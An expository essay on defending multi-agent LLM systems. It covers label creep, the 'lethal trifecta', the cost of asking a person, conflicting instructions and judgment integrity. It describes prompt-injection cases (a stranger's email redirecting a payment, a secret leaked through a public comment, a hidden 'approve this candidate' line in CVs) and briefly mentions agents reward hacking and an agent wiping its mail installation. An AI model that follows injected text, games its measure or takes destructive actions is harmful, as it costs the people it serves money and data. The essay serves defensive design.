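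When an input is labeled "sensitive", everything derived from it gets the label too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures this effect, known as *label creep*, in systems with several agents. The study varied the number of agents and their connections while keeping the task the same size, and counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, but the number of connections to monitor grew, at most with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can talk to every other, ten agents have 45 links and twenty have 190. The analysis used no language model, so it measures how far labels spread, not how many tasks agents complete. Labels for untrusted text would presumably spread in a similar way.

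Researchers and companies have several ways to reduce the cost.

Abadi and Fournet's "Accept" operation lets trusted code regain some of the rights it lost by running untrusted code. The trusted code saves its current rights, runs the untrusted code, and checks the result before restoring them. Whoever writes the Accept takes responsibility for the check, and an auditor knows where to look. Abadi and Fournet assume that a programmer wrote the check before the untrusted code ran. A model that has already read a stranger's email is less able to vouch for the result, so in an agent, ordinary software should do the check. For example, the software might accept a number between 0 and 2,000 from the model that read an invoice and reject everything else.

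*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* limits an agent to trusted sites and masks anything other users have posted there, so the model that controls the computer never reads it. A second model proposes which parts of a page to trust. To protect this model from hostile text, the software shows it the page's structure with each piece of text replaced by its length. Masking a trusted button only stops the agent from using it, but missing one hostile comment breaks the guarantee that the controlling model never reads untrusted text.

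*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites work by Siddiqui and colleagues that gives an output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it, not those of everything the model read. This would let an assistant keep its rights after reading an irrelevant web page. The method depends on knowing which inputs influenced the output, which is still an open problem.

**Removing only the dangerous combination.** Willison (2026) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In July 2026, he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says that an injected instruction can still affect a response's behaviour or accuracy. A similar setting would protect the contents of the company's inbox but wouldn't stop a payment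 to the wrong account, because that theft doesn't require sending private data to the attacker.

The drop rule also has a gap, because it removes rights but not what the model has already read. If the review agent opens a secret vulnerability report and then the stranger's pull request, its rights shrink to the stranger's, which still include posting a public comment, and the agent can put the secret in that comment. The rule protects the report only if the agent reads the pull request first, or if another rule tracks where secrets may go.

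### Who fills in the name

Hardy's compiler could safely declare an authority because its programmers had fixed the choice in the code. If the model fills in the declaration, the stranger's email can influence it as easily as it can influence the account number. Surapani and colleagues argue that when a rule depends on a request's purpose or origin and the software can't reliably supply these facts, a check either refuses too much or relies on "attributes produced by the very model it governs".

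The software around the model should therefore set the name on each call from the login session. In the salary case, every call made in the colleague's session then carries the colleague's name, whatever the model writes, and the HR database rejects the request. This doesn't help when an authorized user is logged in but the model is following someone else's text. In the invoice case, the payment to the stranger carries the bookkeeper's name and goes through.

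Declaring whose request it is serving matters most when an agent holds several people's authority at once, like the assistant with tokens from both Emily and Omar. The call should also identify the request it belongs to, because the same write can be proper in one request and improper in another. If the call says "Bookkeeper, request 4417, pay Harbour Paper", the payment service can compare it with that request, and the bookkeeper can dispute the declaration later.

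### When to ask, and whom

An agent that doubts whose request it is serving gains nothing by asking the person who caused the doubt, as Ash did before wiping its mail installation. It should check a salary request with whoever is responsible for the HR records. It should check a relayed approval with the bookkeeper, contacting her at her own login and not through the agent that relayed the message.

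Asking about everything would wear people out, so a designer has to choose. In a simple model, p is the probability that a payment is wrong, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of interrupting someone. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c.

If a wrong payment would lose $4,000 and asking the bookkeeper takes $5 of their time, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 800. That threshold is low enough that a company might reasonably want the agent to ask before any payment to a new account.

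But the model is a poor source for p, because the stranger wrote the email to look routine and a successful attack makes the estimate too low. Facts that the software can check make better triggers for a question, such as an account number that differs from the one in the supplier register, an amount above the purchase order, or two conflicting orders about one invoice. The model can raise further questions, but it shouldn't be able to cancel one that these facts trigger.

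Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the procedure to the risk. An agent could look things up with a narrow token and a log entry. Medium-risk operations would need a check by the service itself, and payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders would need fresh approval from the person whose authority the agent would be using. They argue that asking "Allow this action?" recreates the original problem. A useful prompt would include the operation, its target and arguments, the sources that influenced it and the authority behind it, and would let the person approve, refuse, narrow or edit the action. For the stranger's email, the bookkeeper would see "new account number, taken from an email received this morning, differs from the register", and could then ring the supplier on the number already on file.

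### Two people who are both entitled

The disagreement over Harbour Paper's invoice is different because both people are who they claim to be. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that agents need an explicit rule for settling such conflicts, which training on one user at a time doesn't provide. Without one, a model may favour the more assertive wording or the role that appears more often. If the bookkeeper writes "URGENT, must go today" and the purchasing manager writes "please hold this one", the agent may pay the invoice because the bookkeeper's wording is more forceful.

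The company can choose among several fixed rules. The agent could follow the most recent instruction, but then the two people could keep overriding each other. It could follow the more senior person, but a senior manager may know nothing about the delivery. For payments, a good default is to keep a hold in place until the person who placed it, or someone with authority over both people, lifts it, because the company can make a late payment tomorrow but may never recover one that it made in error. However, an idle or malicious hold can make a supplier stop delivering, so holds should expire or go to a supervisor after a few days.

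Capability designers have a neater answer when a bookkeeper asks an assistant to make a payment and the purchasing manager tells it not to. The bookkeeper's request reaches the bank through a forwarder of the kind Miller and colleagues describe, and the manager holds the switch that turns the forwarder off. If the manager uses it, the payment fails and the assistant doesn't have to weigh the two messages. This works only because the company decided beforehand that purchasing may stop payments. There may be no such switch when two directors give a shared assistant opposite instructions about the wording of a press release.

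The two people may also be entitled to know different things. The purchasing manager might want the hold because the company is preparing to sue Harbour Paper, which the bookkeeper may have no right to know. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* treats this as a separate problem, because the agent can see more than any of its users and has to decide what to tell each of them. "Purchasing has put this payment on hold" is enough for the bookkeeper, and software can produce that message from the record of the hold without having the model summarise the manager's reasons.

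### What the system should fix and what the model must judge

A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to stop an action, while one close to the bank account has that power but may have only a credential and an amount to go on. Surapani and colleagues describe this trade-off and recommend several layers, with the model as a first filter and checks outside it making the authoritative decision. They also argue that a boundary should not depend on the model because of how agents are trained. Developers train agents to score well on a measurable goal that only approximates what the developers want, and agents sometimes learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose.

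*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* divides its design in this way. In the "cooperative" layer, the agent uses prompts and special functions to handle private data properly. The "mandatory" layer is code that the agent can't influence, so a user who talks the agent into a mistake still has to get past it. Part of that layer calls a second model, which receives only the protected records and the proposed output, not the user's story. This is a good defence against persuasion, but the second model still has to recognise a secret in a paraphrase, so its check is less certain than a comparison of two account numbers.

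The table applies the division to the office cases. It combines the rules with the objections to them, and no one has tested the design as a whole.

| Decision | The system fixes in advance | The model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | The login, permanent account ID or agent that delivered it, and whether it is a principal | Whether the message is out of character, as a reason to ask |
| What may they cause? | A list of permitted effects for each role and task | Which of the permitted tasks the words describe |
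| What may outside text change? | Particular values within limits, such as an amount up to the purchase order | What the text says the value is |
| Whose authority does a call use? | The principal and request number, taken from the session | Nothing |
| When does a person have to decide? | New accounts, large amounts, conflicting orders | Anything else that looks wrong |
| Who prevails in a dispute? | A rule for each kind of decision, or a person to ask | Whether two instructions really conflict |
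| Is the content true or good? | Comparison with records, where records exist | Everything else |

Each kind of judgement the model makes should have limited effect. If it chooses the wrong task from a list of permitted ones, that task's permissions limit the damage. If it suspects fraud, it may stop and ask, but it may never widen a permission, however good its reasons seem. Stopping can also do harm, because an email could persuade the model that a genuine invoice is fake. The software should therefore report every refusal to the bookkeeper.

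With this division, the invoice email leads to a question about the new account, and the HR database refuses the salary request. The review agent works on the pull request without access to the secret reports, so it will miss some problems they would have revealed. The payment agent finds no grant from the bookkeeper to support the relayed approval. Harbour Paper's payment waits until the hold ends. In all five cases, the system needs the model to interpret the request but not to decide how far anyone's authority goes.

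This arrangement can't cover the last row of the table. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates *instruction integrity*, meaning that every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction, from *judgment integrity*, meaning that untrusted text can't distort the agent's reasoning. In its example, an agent reviews a submitted paper. The user asked for the review, so the action is authorized, but the paper's author has a strong incentive to influence the verdict.

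In simplified notation, let D(x) be the decision on a document x, and let δ be any change that is irrelevant to the task. Judgment integrity requires that

D(x + δ) = D(x).

A company could test its CV screener against this condition by scoring a few hundred CVs, adding a hidden line such as "approve this candidate" to each, and scoring them again. Any difference larger than the normal variation between runs is a violation. The test covers only the lines the company thought to add, and the company also has to decide which lines are irrelevant. A hidden line that claims a law degree is relevant to the job, so a change in the score is consistent with the condition even if the candidate has no degree. The company would have to check with the university to catch the false claim.
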